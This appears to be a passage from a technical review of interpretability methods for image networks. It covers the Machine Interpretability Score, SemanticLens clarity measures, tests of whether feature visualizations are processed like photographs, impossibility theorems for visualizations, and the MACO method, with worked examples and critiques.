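Testing units on people is slow and expensive. The 2023 test cost at least 12,000 US dollars and covered only 767 units. Zimmermann and colleagues released the answers partly so that others could learn to predict a unit's human score without recruiting anyone. A year later, the same group published a method for doing this, the Machine Interpretability Score, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024). They applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Testing that many units on people would have cost over a billion dollars at the same price per unit.

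### Replacing the participant

A participant can solve a forced-choice trial by judging which query image looks more like each set of reference images. The score replaces that judgement with DreamSim, which combines several image networks tuned on people's judgements of which pictures look alike. DreamSim turns each image into a vector and measures the similarity of two images by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way.

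Let E⁺ be the nine strongly activating reference photographs and E⁻ the nine weakly activating ones, and let q⁺ and q⁻ be the two queries. The similarity s(q, E) is the average similarity between q and the nine images in E. The score first works out how much more each query resembles the strong references than the weak ones:

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

It then converts the gap between the two queries into a probability of choosing correctly:

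p = σ(α · [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is 0.5 when the gap is zero and approaches 1 as the gap grows. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials with different images. The constant α sets how quickly p rises. Zimmermann and colleagues fitted only this constant to human answers, using a random 5% of the units.

They give α as 0.16, which can't be right if α multiplies the gap. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the gap is at most 4 and p could never exceed 0.65, yet some units score 0.99. Dividing the gap by 0.16 gives values in the reported range, so the calculation presumably divides by α. The example below also divides by 0.16, using invented similarities for the dog-and-carpet unit.

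| Query | Similarity to strong references (dogs) | Similarity to weak references | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier (strong) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bridge (weak) | 0.22 | 0.32 | −0.10 |

The gap is 0.35, and 0.35/0.16 is about 2.2, so p is 0.90. If the other 19 trials were similar, the unit would score 0.90 and count as easy to interpret.

### Agreement with people

Zimmermann and colleagues compared the score with the human results from 2023 and repeated the comparison with two older similarity models, LPIPS and DISTS. The table gives Pearson correlations.

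| Similarity model | Averages for each network and test setting | Single units |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.98 | about 0.5 |
| DISTS | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| DreamSim | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The correlation for single units is the more impressive result. Each human score is based on only about 30 answers, so the researchers estimate that no method could do much better than 0.82.

The first column is a weak test because all three models do almost equally well there, even though LPIPS predicts single units poorly. The averages cover 14 conditions from nine networks, because people saw two of the networks in several settings. All nine networks scored about 80% with photographs, so much of the spread probably comes from the extra settings. A correlation of 0.98 therefore doesn't show that the score can rank networks only a few points apart.

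The researchers also tested predictions made in advance. In GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they took units that people hadn't yet seen and picked the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. The high-scoring units averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the low-scoring ones averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. They then ran the usual test with 236 crowd workers. People did best on the high-scoring units, worse on randomly chosen ones and worst on the low-scoring ones, and their accuracy was close to the predictions. The correlation between score and accuracy across the new units was 0.85, though choosing only extremes tends to raise a correlation. The experiment does show that the score can be used to find units that people will struggle with.

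### A tail of very hard units

Almost all of the 835 networks come from timm, a public library of image models, and all were trained on ImageNet, at least in the final stage. The researchers left out each network's first and last layers, along with units whose output never changes. These units are usually rare, but they make up more than 5% of the units in 22 networks.

The networks' average scores range from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet has the highest. Among the nine networks from the human test, the two vision transformers and ConvNeXt scored lowest. Scores vary much more between units within a network. The best units score about 0.95 in almost every network, so the averages differ mainly because of the worst units.

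In the networks with the widest spread, the scores have two peaks. The larger peak resembles the distribution in an ordinary network, while the smaller lies slightly above 0.5, where the similarity model performs barely better than chance. A minority of such low-scoring units can substantially lower a network's average. If three quarters of a network's units averaged 0.90 and the rest 0.55, the network would average 0.81, near the bottom of the ranking, although most of its units would be as easy to interpret as those in other networks.

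The workshop version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, shows one hard-to-interpret unit from each of the four networks with the widest spread. The networks are three sizes of ResMLP and one GMixer, which use fully connected layers in place of both convolution and attention. Three of the four units are in layers that mix information between image positions. A unit there may represent a position in the image rather than a feature. If so, the photographs that activate it most strongly would have no common subject. Part of the tail may therefore come from how units were defined.

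### Layers, accuracy and training

Fully connected layers score highest on average, followed by convolutional layers, then batch normalization and layer normalization (which rescales activations within each image). The differences are small but statistically significant because there are so many units.

Depth has a larger effect. Scores start high, fall over the first fifth of the network, rise steadily and drop again in the last tenth. Zimmermann and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between depth and score for convolutional and fully connected layers, but they sorted the layers into 30 groups by depth and used each group's average. The correlation therefore shows that the average trend is smooth, but is little guide to how well depth predicts the score of any particular layer. If depth predicts individual scores weakly, that may be why the human test, with 84 units per network, found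 little effect of depth in networks trained only on ImageNet.

Wider layers also tend to score higher, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. For convolutional and fully connected layers, the Pearson correlation between width and score is 0.94 and the rank correlation is 0.70, both over only five groups. Wide layers often come late in a network, so depth could explain part of the effect. The researchers treat the correlation as a hint that widening layers may improve interpretability more than adding layers.

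More accurate networks tend to have lower interpretability scores. The paper's chart gives a Pearson correlation of −0.54 between ImageNet accuracy and average score, while the text gives −0.5. Accuracy would then account for 25% to 30% of the variation between networks. Many of the 835 networks are closely related, such as ResNet-50s that differ only in their training recipe, so they provide less independent evidence than 835 unrelated networks would. The correlation may also reflect differences in network design rather than accuracy itself.

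Following a single network through training avoids the last problem. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) and scored it after each one. The average score jumped to around 0.93 after the first epoch, mostly because of the later layers, and then declined while accuracy kept rising. They suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as the color blue, which is weak evidence for a fish, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognize.

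Before any training, the average score was already well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so a unit evidently doesn't need to have learned anything to score well. The untrained units depended heavily on colour, so the photographs that activated each one most strongly looked alike.

### Comparing a unit's top images with each other

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed a simpler measure. Its interpretability index is the average similarity, measured with LPIPS, between all pairs of the five images that activate a unit most. It doesn't use queries or weakly activating images.

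To check LPIPS against people, they simulated the forced-choice test by picking the query most similar to any one of the nine strong references. They then measured how well these picks predicted people's choices for ResNet-50 units, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.71, in the early layers, and scores were lower in later ones. They therefore confined most of their analysis to an early layer and to a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. Their index is thus weak evidence about ImageNet classifiers, and it is least reliable in the later layers, where units are hardest to describe.

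Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use a similar idea with newer image models. SemanticLens collects a unit's strongest images, typically 30, and crops each to the part that matters most for the unit. A model such as CLIP then turns the crops into vectors v₁, …, vₙ. Clarity is the average cosine over all pairs:

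clarity = average of cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), over all i ≠ j

For polysemanticity, a clustering method splits the vectors into two groups and adds up each group to get two vectors, A and B:

polysemanticity = 1 − cos(A, B)

Suppose two crops have a cosine similarity of 0.8 if they are of the same kind and 0.2 if they are of different kinds. A unit with 30 dog crops gets a clarity of 0.80 and a polysemanticity of about 0.02, because any two groups of dogs point in nearly the same direction. With 15 dogs and 15 cars, clarity falls to 0.49 and polysemanticity rises to 0.75. With 27 dogs and 3 cars, polysemanticity is still about 0.76 if the clustering separates the cars, so a small second theme raises the score about as much as a large one.

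Dreyer and colleagues recruited more than 218 crowd workers and ran separate studies of clarity, polysemanticity and the similarity of two units' images. The computed measures correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74. When participants had to find the odd one out among three concepts, the measures often did better than they did, although the researchers note that crowd workers have an incentive to hurry. Because the studies asked people about the example images, they support the claim that clarity tracks how coherent a set of images looks to people, but they don't show whether people can predict how the unit will respond.

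ResNets score better than vision transformers on both SemanticLens and the Machine Interpretability Score. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that ReLU helps because it ties a high activation to the presence of a specific pattern, while many transformers use other activation functions. But their cropping method wasn't available for transformers, so they approximated it with enlarged activation maps. If the approximation left more background in the crops, it would have lowered the transformers' clarity scores for reasons unrelated to their units.

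The two studies disagree about better-trained networks. Dreyer and colleagues found clearer units in a ResNet-50 with longer training and higher accuracy than in the standard version, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues saw scores decline with training. Both could be right, because they covered different layers. SemanticLens measured only the layer just before the output, where longer training seems to make units more specific to one class, and CLIP will tend to rate pictures of one class as similar. The Machine Interpretability Score averages over nearly all layers. Neither result justifies a general claim that accuracy makes units easier or harder to understand.

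Training choices also affect clarity. Dreyer and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, made a VGG-13's units clearer but also more redundant. Dropout barely changed ResNets. A penalty on large activations improved all of the researchers' measures.

### Flaws that agreement with people can't reveal

The Machine Interpretability Score was built to match a human test, so it can match that test's mistakes as well. One of them is visible in the formula. Rearranging the gap between the queries gives

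[s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁺)] + [s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻)]

The first bracket compares the queries with the photographs that excite the unit. The second compares them with the photographs that don't, which is the elimination strategy that Colin and colleagues found people using. The brackets have equal weight, and in the terrier example they contribute 0.28 and 0.07. Replacing the dogs with photographs that resemble both queries equally would reduce the first bracket to zero, but the second would still give p = 0.61.

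For people, this advantage was 6.4 points larger on ResNet-50 than on ViT-B/32. That is more than half the 11-point gap between the best and worst of the 835 networks. If the score has similar baselines, correcting for them could reorder much of the ranking. Computing the score with uninformative strong references would show whether it does, and would require no participants. The index of Klindt and colleagues and the clarity measure avoid the problem because they ignore weakly activating images.

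All three rely on a unit's strongest images. Even the polysemanticity measure would detect only dogs in the invented dog-and-carpet unit. When Klindt and colleagues drew both the references and the queries from less extreme activations, accuracy on their simulated test fell, much as people's accuracy had on harder queries. The Machine Interpretability Score can also use less extreme queries, but its main results come from the 200 photographs at each end of the ranking.

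A low score can also mislead. DreamSim compares whole images, and the photographs that most strongly activate a curve detector may share little except an arc somewhere in the frame. A person can spot the arc even if the photographs get a low similarity score. The correlation of 0.80 suggests that such cases are too rare to distort the average much, but someone who uses the score to discard particular units could still discard an interpretable one.

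These limits would matter more if researchers trained networks to score well, which Zimmermann and colleagues hope a future version of the score will allow. A network could then raise its score if the 200 photographs that activate each unit most strongly looked more alike, even if the unit's responses to the remaining million or so were no more predictable.

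## Whether GoogLeNet processes visualizations like photographs

The human tests measured whether people can use an image to predict a unit's response. Geirhos and colleagues asked whether the network itself processes feature visualizations the way it processes photographs. A synthetic image might excite the "tabby cat" unit through a path in the network that no photograph of a cat activates. The image would then be a poor guide to how the network recognizes cats, however clear it looked. Such a mismatch could also partly explain why photographs helped participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiments more than synthetic images did.

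### Comparing activations layer by layer

The check uses units in GoogLeNet's last layer, which produce the class scores, because a researcher has to know which photographs to compare a visualization with. Training assigns a class only to these units, so their visualizations can be compared with photographs of that class. For a hidden unit, the researcher would first have to decide what it responds to, which is what the visualization was supposed to show.

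Geirhos and colleagues drew ten of the 1,000 classes at random and made ten visualizations for each, using the method from *Feature Visualization*. They fed these images back into the network and recorded the activations in its 138 layers and sub-layers. They did the same with photographs from ImageNet's validation set, leaving out those that the network misclassified. In each layer they then measured the similarity between

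- two photographs of the same class,
- two photographs of different classes,
- a photograph and a visualization of the same class.

Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each activation with its rank in the layer and compares the two rankings. For n activations without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between an activation's two ranks. Imagine a layer with only five activations. A photograph produces 8, 5, 3, 1 and 0.2, and a visualization produces 60, 90, 10, 2 and 5. The first two swap places, as do the last two, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. The visualization's larger numbers make no difference. This is useful because synthetic images excite units much more strongly than photographs do. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity led to the same conclusion.

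Any two images share some activity, so a raw correlation is hard to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues therefore rescaled the results for each layer:

normalized similarity = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_vis is the average similarity between visualizations and photographs of the same class, and the other two terms are the averages for pairs of photographs from the same class and from different classes. A normalized similarity of 1 means a visualization resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another. A value of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. For example, if the similarity were 0.40 between two tabby photographs, 0.20 between photographs of a tabby and a pizza, and 0.22 between a tabby photograph and a tabby visualization, the normalized similarity would be (0.22 − 0.20)/(0.40 − 0.20), or 0.10.

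In GoogLeNet, the similarity between visualizations and photographs of the same class stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a photograph of an aeroplane had little more in common with an aeroplane visualization than with a photograph of a flower.

Some of that late rise probably results from how the visualizations are made. The search raises a class score, most easily by increasing the activations of units just below it that have positive weights for the class. Photographs of the class also activate many of these units. The two kinds of image can therefore produce similar activations near the output even if earlier layers process them differently.

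Two features of the measurement make the early layers hard to interpret. First, the correlation compares activations position by position, and the largest layer has 802,816 activations. Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle of the frame, while a visualization often scatters fragments of it everywhere, so some of the mismatch may reflect layout. Second, photographs of one class may be barely more alike than photographs of different classes in some layers. Geirhos and colleagues dropped layers where the average similarities within and between classes differed by less than 0.01, but in a layer with a gap of 0.015, a change of 0.005 in s_vis would still move the normalized value by a third. They averaged over seven neighbouring layers to reduce this noise. The flat stretch continues well into the middle of the network, though, where units respond to parts of objects and these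 problems seem less likely to explain it.

The sample was also small. Comparing every pair of photographs from different classes would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the researchers compared only a fraction of the pairs from their ten classes. The shaded band around their curve shows how much the values vary, not whether a difference is statistically significant.

### Unusual photographs and other networks

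To test whether GoogLeNet processes visualizations differently simply because they are unusual images, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the two photographic baselines with other collections. ImageNet-V2 contains newer photographs of the same 1,000 classes, on which standard networks lose roughly 10 to 15% in accuracy. NINCO contains only photographs of things outside those classes. In both collections, GoogLeNet still processed photographs of the same class much more similarly than it processed ImageNet photographs and visualizations, except in the last few layers.

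An ordinary change of dataset therefore can't explain the result. But the control compared unusual photographs with one another, not with standard photographs of the same class. A pencil drawing of a tabby would be a more informative test. If GoogLeNet classified the drawing correctly but its activations looked nothing like those for photographs until the last few layers, a low score would be normal for any picture that isn't a photograph, and so would be weaker evidence against feature visualization in particular.

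*Feature Accentuation* (2024) later repeated the check with Pearson correlation and again found low similarity for ordinary visualizations. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) tested whether other architectures assign class visualizations to the right class. With the method that Geirhos and colleagues used, ResNet-50 was correct for 21% of them, DenseNet-121 for 16%, a ConvNeXt for 60%, and two large vision transformers for 25% and 17%.

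These figures are far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, but low for images made to raise one class's score. One likely reason is that the search doesn't penalize high scores for other classes, so it can add patterns that raise another class's score even more. Görgün and colleagues also plotted activations from the layer just before the output for five dog breeds. The photographs formed five separate clusters, while the standard visualizations fell together at a single point away from all of them. The plot reduces many dimensions to two, so the distances in it mean little, but the visualizations evidently didn't fall among photographs of their own breeds.

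This result looks worse than the late recovery in GoogLeNet, but the networks differ, and researchers have tuned the standard method mostly on GoogLeNet. Görgün and colleagues were also testing that method as a rival to their own. Their results make it unlikely that the problem is unique to GoogLeNet. However, Görgün and colleagues examined only the end of each network, so their results don't show whether the two-thirds pattern occurs in other networks.

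### Passing the check

A low score is evidence against the claim that a visualization shows how the network processes photographs of a class. The pattern in the visualization still excites the unit, by construction.

A visualization could score high and still mislead people about what a unit detects. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of training photographs in which every cow stands on grass. A unit might respond only to the grass, while its visualization shows a realistic cow in a meadow. The network would process this image much like the photographs, so the visualization would score high. But anyone who saw it would probably think the unit detects cows.

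Natural exemplars pass this test automatically because they are photographs, yet they gave a misleading picture of the monarch unit in AlexNet. Passing the test is therefore not enough to show that an explanation is reliable.

Some newer methods pass the check by design because they bring visualizations closer to natural processing. *Feature Accentuation* begins with a photograph and penalizes changes in its activations at a chosen layer. The resulting images resembled photographs of their class more closely than those photographs resembled one another. Because the method optimizes for something close to what the check measures, this score is weak evidence that the images explain the unit better. *Feature Accentuation* also warns that realistic images aren't automatically good explanations.

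### One feature or a whole photograph

A defender of feature visualization can reply that the check is the wrong test, since a synthetic image is meant to isolate the cause of a unit's activity. A photograph of a tabby also contains a sofa, a window and indoor light. An image that showed only the decisive feature would leave these out, so it should produce different activations from the photograph.

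This reply has some merit because the check uses Spearman's correlation, which gives every activation in a layer the same weight, however little it affects the output. Suppose photographs of tabbies share unusual activity in 50 of a layer's 500 units, of which five respond to the cat's face and the other 45 to its usual surroundings. If the 50 contributed equally to the similarity, a visualization that excited only the five would score about 0.1, even if those five accounted for the whole class score. Weighting each activation by its contribution to the class score would be a fairer test of an image that isolates a single feature.

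There is also some evidence that synthetic images can reveal what a network relies on. *Probing the Probes* (2025) made them for concept directions, which are mixtures of a layer's activations that stand for something like "boat" or "horse". Some directions came from a classifier trained on whole images, and others from training that used the object's outline. The images for the first kind contained more water around boats, more road around cars and more grass or hay around horses, which showed that these directions had picked up the background. The comparison covers six concepts, relies on visual inspection and concerns directions instead of single units, but it is the kind of result the defender's argument predicts.

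Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in its low-level features, but they expect the two to agree in higher layers, which respond to object parts and more complex concepts. If the tabby visualization isolates a face, the units that respond to faces in photographs should also respond to it, and the similarity should rise at least a little above 0 in the middle layers. A score near 0 could mean either that the network processed the visualization along a different path or that the isolated feature involved too few units to affect the correlation noticeably, and this check can't distinguish the two.

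*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) gives an example of another route. The researchers used models that turn images into vectors instead of sorting them into classes, and made sparse edits to a white canvas until its vector was close to that of a target. People could see no trace of the target in the results. When the researchers gradually blended such an image into a real photograph of the target, the similarity often dropped sharply before it recovered. It would probably have changed more smoothly if the edits had contained some of what the model responds to in the photograph. These images had far less natural structure than a regularized feature visualization, so they show only that a search can find a separate route, not that the standard method usually does. The same blending test on GoogLeNet's class visualizations would help settle the question.

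The defender's reply may therefore hold for some units and not others, and we can't tell which from the visualizations alone. It probably holds for the curve detectors, because several other methods supported what their visualizations showed. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to suggest hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

### What a peak leaves open

The second half of their argument is mathematical and would apply even to a perfect search. It concerns whether someone who knew which images maximize and minimize a unit's activation, and the activation for each, could predict the unit's response to a third image.

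A function of a single number x between 0 and 1 is enough to show the difficulty. Think of x as a dial that gradually turns the minimizing image into the maximizing one. Two possible units are

f₁(x) = 0.02x + 1.96 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

f₂(x) = 1.98x − 1.96 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

| x | f₁(x) | f₂(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.75 | 0.505 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

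Both functions increase throughout, from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. A perfect feature visualization would therefore return the same two images and the same two activations for both. But at x = 0.5, one unit's activation is 0.01 and the other's is 0.99. A guess of 0.5 would be off by 0.49 for either unit, and any other guess would be further off for one of them.

Geirhos and colleagues prove this in general. Let the inputs be all images with pixel values between 0 and 1, and let f be a unit with activations in the same range. The visualization supplies four things: the minimizing image, the maximizing image, and the values f_min and f_max. A decoder is any rule, human or mechanical, that turns these four into a prediction for every other image. One trivial decoder always predicts the halfway value, and its error is never more than

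(f_max − f_min) / 2

By the theorem, no decoder can guarantee anything better, because for every decoder and every f, there is a function f′ with the same four values for which the decoder's largest error is at least this big. By a second theorem, no decoder can guarantee the right answer even on the easier task of saying whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum, unless the unit is constant.

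For example, a second unit could match the dog-and-carpet unit's activations for dogs but have an activation of 0 for carpets. The two units could have identical visualizations, because the activations for carpets are far below either unit's maximum.

### Which assumptions restore a guarantee

Knowing more about f rules out some alternatives, but even surprisingly strong assumptions leave too many. In the table, "no" means that the visualization can't guarantee a correct prediction, although a guess may still be right.

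| What is known about the unit | Its value to any desired accuracy | Whether the value is nearer the maximum or minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is part of a neural network, even a trained one | No | No |
| It is made of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only increases, or only decreases | No | No |
| It is convex (it never rises above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
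| It can't change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is linear, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The two functions above cover three of these rows because both are increasing, both consist of two linear pieces, and a tiny ReLU network can compute either. Convexity helps a little, reducing the unavoidable error from half the range to a quarter.

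A limit on the rate of change, known as a Lipschitz constant, is more useful. If the function can't rise by more than 1.2 per unit of x, then at x = 0.5 it can't be above 0.6, and it can't be below 0.4 if it still has to reach 1. With a limit of 2, it could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the limit doesn't help. Adversarial examples show that the outputs of image classifiers generally change quickly with the input. Training a network to resist such examples tends to lower the rate, which may be one reason people predicted units' responses from synthetic images better in the robust ResNet-50 than in the ordinary one.

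The guarantee fails even for linear functions of several inputs. For example, with two pixels p and q, the units 0.99p + 0.01(1 − q) and 0.01p + 0.99(1 − q) both reach their maximum of 1 when p is fully bright and q fully dark, and their minimum of 0 in the opposite case. But when both pixels are fully bright, the first unit outputs 0.99 and the second 0.01. The best image shows whether each pixel raises or lowers the unit's output, but not by how much, because the search drives every pixel to its limit.

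Regularization might help. A penalty on strong pixels would tend to make the search use pixels in proportion to their weights, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this could make linear units predictable again. The theorem covers the maximum without regularization, so it doesn't strictly apply to the regularized images that researchers use in practice. For nonlinear units, nobody has shown that regularization restores a guarantee.

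### From the worst case to trained networks

The theorem shows that a misleading alternative always exists, but not that training often produces one. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions, which a network could easily learn. Nobody knows how often networks do learn them, and finding out would require a much better theory of what training on realistic data produces.

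Two details make the result less alarming than it looks in the table. The row for trained networks includes networks trained on any data, so the proof can use training data chosen to produce the awkward function. The theorem doesn't show that training on ImageNet produces such functions. The proof also measures a decoder by its largest error over all possible pixel grids, almost none of which look like photographs. A decoder could fail badly on some patch of noise and still do well on nearly every photograph.

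Still, someone with access to a real network can alter it so that its visualizations are misleading about its behaviour, while its accuracy barely changes.

Geirhos and colleagues argue that people's success with synthetic references in the forced-choice test is compatible with the theorem, because a person's way of reading the images can happen to suit some functions but will then fail on others with the same peaks. This is logically sound, but participants only see units from trained networks. If they do well on most of those units, the functions on which they would fail must be less common in trained networks, at least for images near the two extremes. The evidence fits the theorem's warning much better away from the extremes, where accuracy on ResNet-50 fell almost to chance.

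The same reasoning applies to the photographs that activate a neuron most. Two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ nearby, so these photographs guarantee no more about the neuron than a synthetic peak does. The theorem therefore can't explain why people did better with photographs. The layer-by-layer check might, because it identifies a difference between photographs and synthetic images.

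Experiments on trained networks also show that an image that strongly activates a unit can be a poor guide to how the unit responds to similar images. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) studied 12 class units in a robust ResNet-50, starting from ten strongly activating photographs for each. Its search found images that stayed fairly close to a photograph but silenced the unit, and others that differed substantially from the photograph but kept the activation at the same level. Because an algorithm searched for these images specifically, units may respond more regularly to ordinary photographs. But the network had been trained to resist small changes to its input, which should have made its responses more regular than those of most networks.

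Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether simpler units are easier to understand, as the theory suggests. For 84 GoogLeNet units, they started from each unit's 20 most activating photographs, followed gradient ascent for 512 steps and measured how sharply the path turned. A linear function's path would be straight. Units whose paths turned less at the start were easier for people to predict from feature visualizations, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning angle and human score (p = 0.001). The correlation weakened when they included later steps. A second measure, the distance of the whole path from a straight line, had almost no correlation with the human scores (0.02, p = 0.86). The researchers call these results preliminary. They tried two measures and many path lengths, so the small p-value for the best combination overstates the evidence.

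## Feature visualization for deeper networks and transformers

A synthetic image depends on both the unit and the optimization procedure used to generate it, and researchers tuned that procedure mostly on GoogLeNet. The same settings often produce unreadable images for deep ResNets and vision transformers. Newer methods produce much better-looking images, but a more recognizable image doesn't necessarily explain the unit more accurately.

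### A recipe made for one network

The usual recipe comes from *Feature Visualization*. It uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to stripes a few pixels wide. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The search adjusts these waves instead of the pixels:

x = F⁻¹(w · z)

Here z holds the waves and F⁻¹ turns them back into pixels. The fixed weights w amplify the broad waves so that fine noise has less influence. A researcher also has to choose the random transformations applied before each step, the weight of the variety term and the number of steps.

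*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports that deeper networks need more and stronger transformations, and that no number of transformations is enough for modern networks. The researchers made visualizations for all 1,000 class units of a ViT and averaged the magnitudes of their Fourier components. The visualizations had far more energy in the high-frequency components than ImageNet photographs do. The researchers had not seen this with VGG. They suspect the weights w stop working in very deep networks, but they didn't test this by changing w.

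Zimmermann and colleagues adapted the variety term's weight and the number of steps for their nine-network comparison. They had to choose the two together because a heavier term slows the search. To find the heaviest term that still let the images match a unit's strongest photographs, they started with a weight of 1 and repeatedly multiplied it by ten until the images fell short, then halved the interval between the last two weights six times. If a weight of 10 worked and 100 failed, this would locate the limit to within about 1.4.

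The procedure guarantees a minimum activation but doesn't equalize activations across networks. One network's generated images may activate its units barely more than photographs do, while another's may activate them many times more strongly. The procedure also doesn't change the Fourier weights. If Fel and colleagues are right about the cause, a deep network could still get poor images and a low human score for reasons unrelated to its units, though this wouldn't affect its score with photographs.

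### Units in vision transformers

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) adapted the search to ViTs in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*. A ViT unit produces one value per patch, so they maximized the sum over all patches and penalized differences between neighbouring pixels. At each of 400 steps, they made eight copies of the image, shifted each by up to 32 pixels, changed its colours at random and added noise. The standard deviation of the noise fell from 0.5 to zero over the run.

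Ghiasi and colleagues' main model, ViT-B/16, represents each image patch by 768 numbers. In each block, a small fully connected network called the feed-forward layer expands these to 3,072, applies GELU and compresses them back to 768. Visualizing units in the expanded layer gave readable images. Visualizing the keys, queries and values that self-attention computes for each patch mostly gave high-frequency patterns, especially in deep layers. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that 768 units are too few to represent the features separately.

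Width may be only part of the explanation. GELU acts on each of the 3,072 units separately, which favors aligning features with individual units during training. Self-attention compares keys and queries only through their dot product, which doesn't change when both are rotated in the same way. Individual key and query units therefore have no special status, and adding more of them might not help.

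Zimmermann and colleagues rejected this procedure as a random search because of the added noise. That seems too harsh, since the published formulas add the noise to temporary copies and the image itself still follows the gradient. In effect, the search maximizes the unit's average activation over noisy versions of an image, so the result describes a smoothed version of the unit rather than the unit itself. With weaker noise or none, Zimmermann and colleagues got unintelligible pictures, so the unsmoothed unit evidently also responds to patterns that people can't interpret.

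Ghiasi and colleagues paired each unit's visualization with the photographs that most activated the unit and a map of the patches that activated it. One visualization looked like gravel. The matching photograph showed a lizard on a pebbly road, and the map highlighted the road but not the lizard. They applied the method to 38 transformers but judged the images by eye.

Visualizations from ViTs had more convincing backgrounds than those from convolutional networks, which suggested that ViTs make better use of background information. The researchers tested this separately by masking the main object in ImageNet photographs. ViT-B/16 still had the right class among its top five for about 32% of them, compared with 19% for ResNet-50. This result supports a claim about whole networks, not the descriptions of single units.

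### MACO keeps the waves at natural strength

Fel and colleagues' own method, MACO (short for "magnitude constrained optimization"), prevents the search from adding energy to the fine waves:

1. Average each wave's magnitude over ImageNet photographs and fix it at that value, r.
2. Combine these magnitudes with the current phases φ to make an image, x = F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ}).
3. Add slight noise and enlarge a random crop, which covers 25% of the image on average.
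4. Measure the unit's activation and adjust only the phases to raise it. Repeat for 256 steps.

Changing only the phases can still change an image a lot. For example, if a wave of magnitude 1 and another of magnitude 1/3 and a third of the wavelength have their crests aligned, they form a narrow bright stripe that peaks at 1.33. Shifting the shorter wave by half its wavelength gives a broader band with steeper sides that never exceeds 0.94. Fel and colleagues chose to optimize phase because people rely on it more than on magnitude to recognize objects. An optional mask then hides the parts of the image that mattered least during the optimization.

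The table compares MACO with the standard Fourier method on 500 class units per network. Plausibility is the distance between the generated images and photographs of the class, measured in the network's intermediate layers. FID compares whole sets of images using a separate network. Lower scores are better for both. The last column averages the accuracy of six other classifiers on the generated images.

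| Network | Plausibility: MACO / Fourier | FID: MACO / Fourier | Recognized by other networks: MACO / Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1,473 / 1,815 | 231 / 250 | 81% / 40% |
| ViT | 1,097 / 1,817 | 242 / 258 | 64% / 40% |
| ResNetV2 | 1,248 / 1,837 | 313 / 318 | 91% / 38% |

MACO scores best in every comparison, although its FID is only 2% better on ResNetV2. Images that resemble the class score better on all three measures. If one network had learned an odd shortcut that the other six had not, an image showing the shortcut would probably score worse in the last column than a generic picture of the class.

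Activation is closer to a test of faithfulness. On FlexiViT, MACO's images raised the class score to 5.12, compared with 3.22 for the standard method, so they also did better on this measure. But removing the mask, the crops and the noise raised the score to 11.7 and made the images less natural, so the images that activate a unit most are not the ones people find most plausible.

*Feature Accentuation* found that, on GoogLeNet, MACO produced images that were slightly noisier and lower in contrast than those from the Fourier method, and recommended MACO mainly for deeper models.

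### Whether MACO's images help people

Fel and colleagues also ran the test in which people choose between two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part. They used 19 class units from each of VGG16, ResNet-50 and a ViT. In a pilot with the original placement of the squares, people were right in 83% of trials without seeing any visualizations, because one square often covered only background. The researchers therefore moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object.

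Among 174 participants, MACO's images helped significantly more than the standard ones, which were not significantly better than no images. The study reports differences in log-odds. If people without images were right 60% of the time, its estimates would put accuracy at about 66% with standard images, 75% with MACO with its mask, and 79% with MACO without it. The difference between the two versions of MACO wasn't significant.

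The researchers had excluded 17 other people for scoring significantly below chance. Removing only unusually low scores raises the averages, and could bias the comparison if the excluded people were unevenly spread across the conditions.

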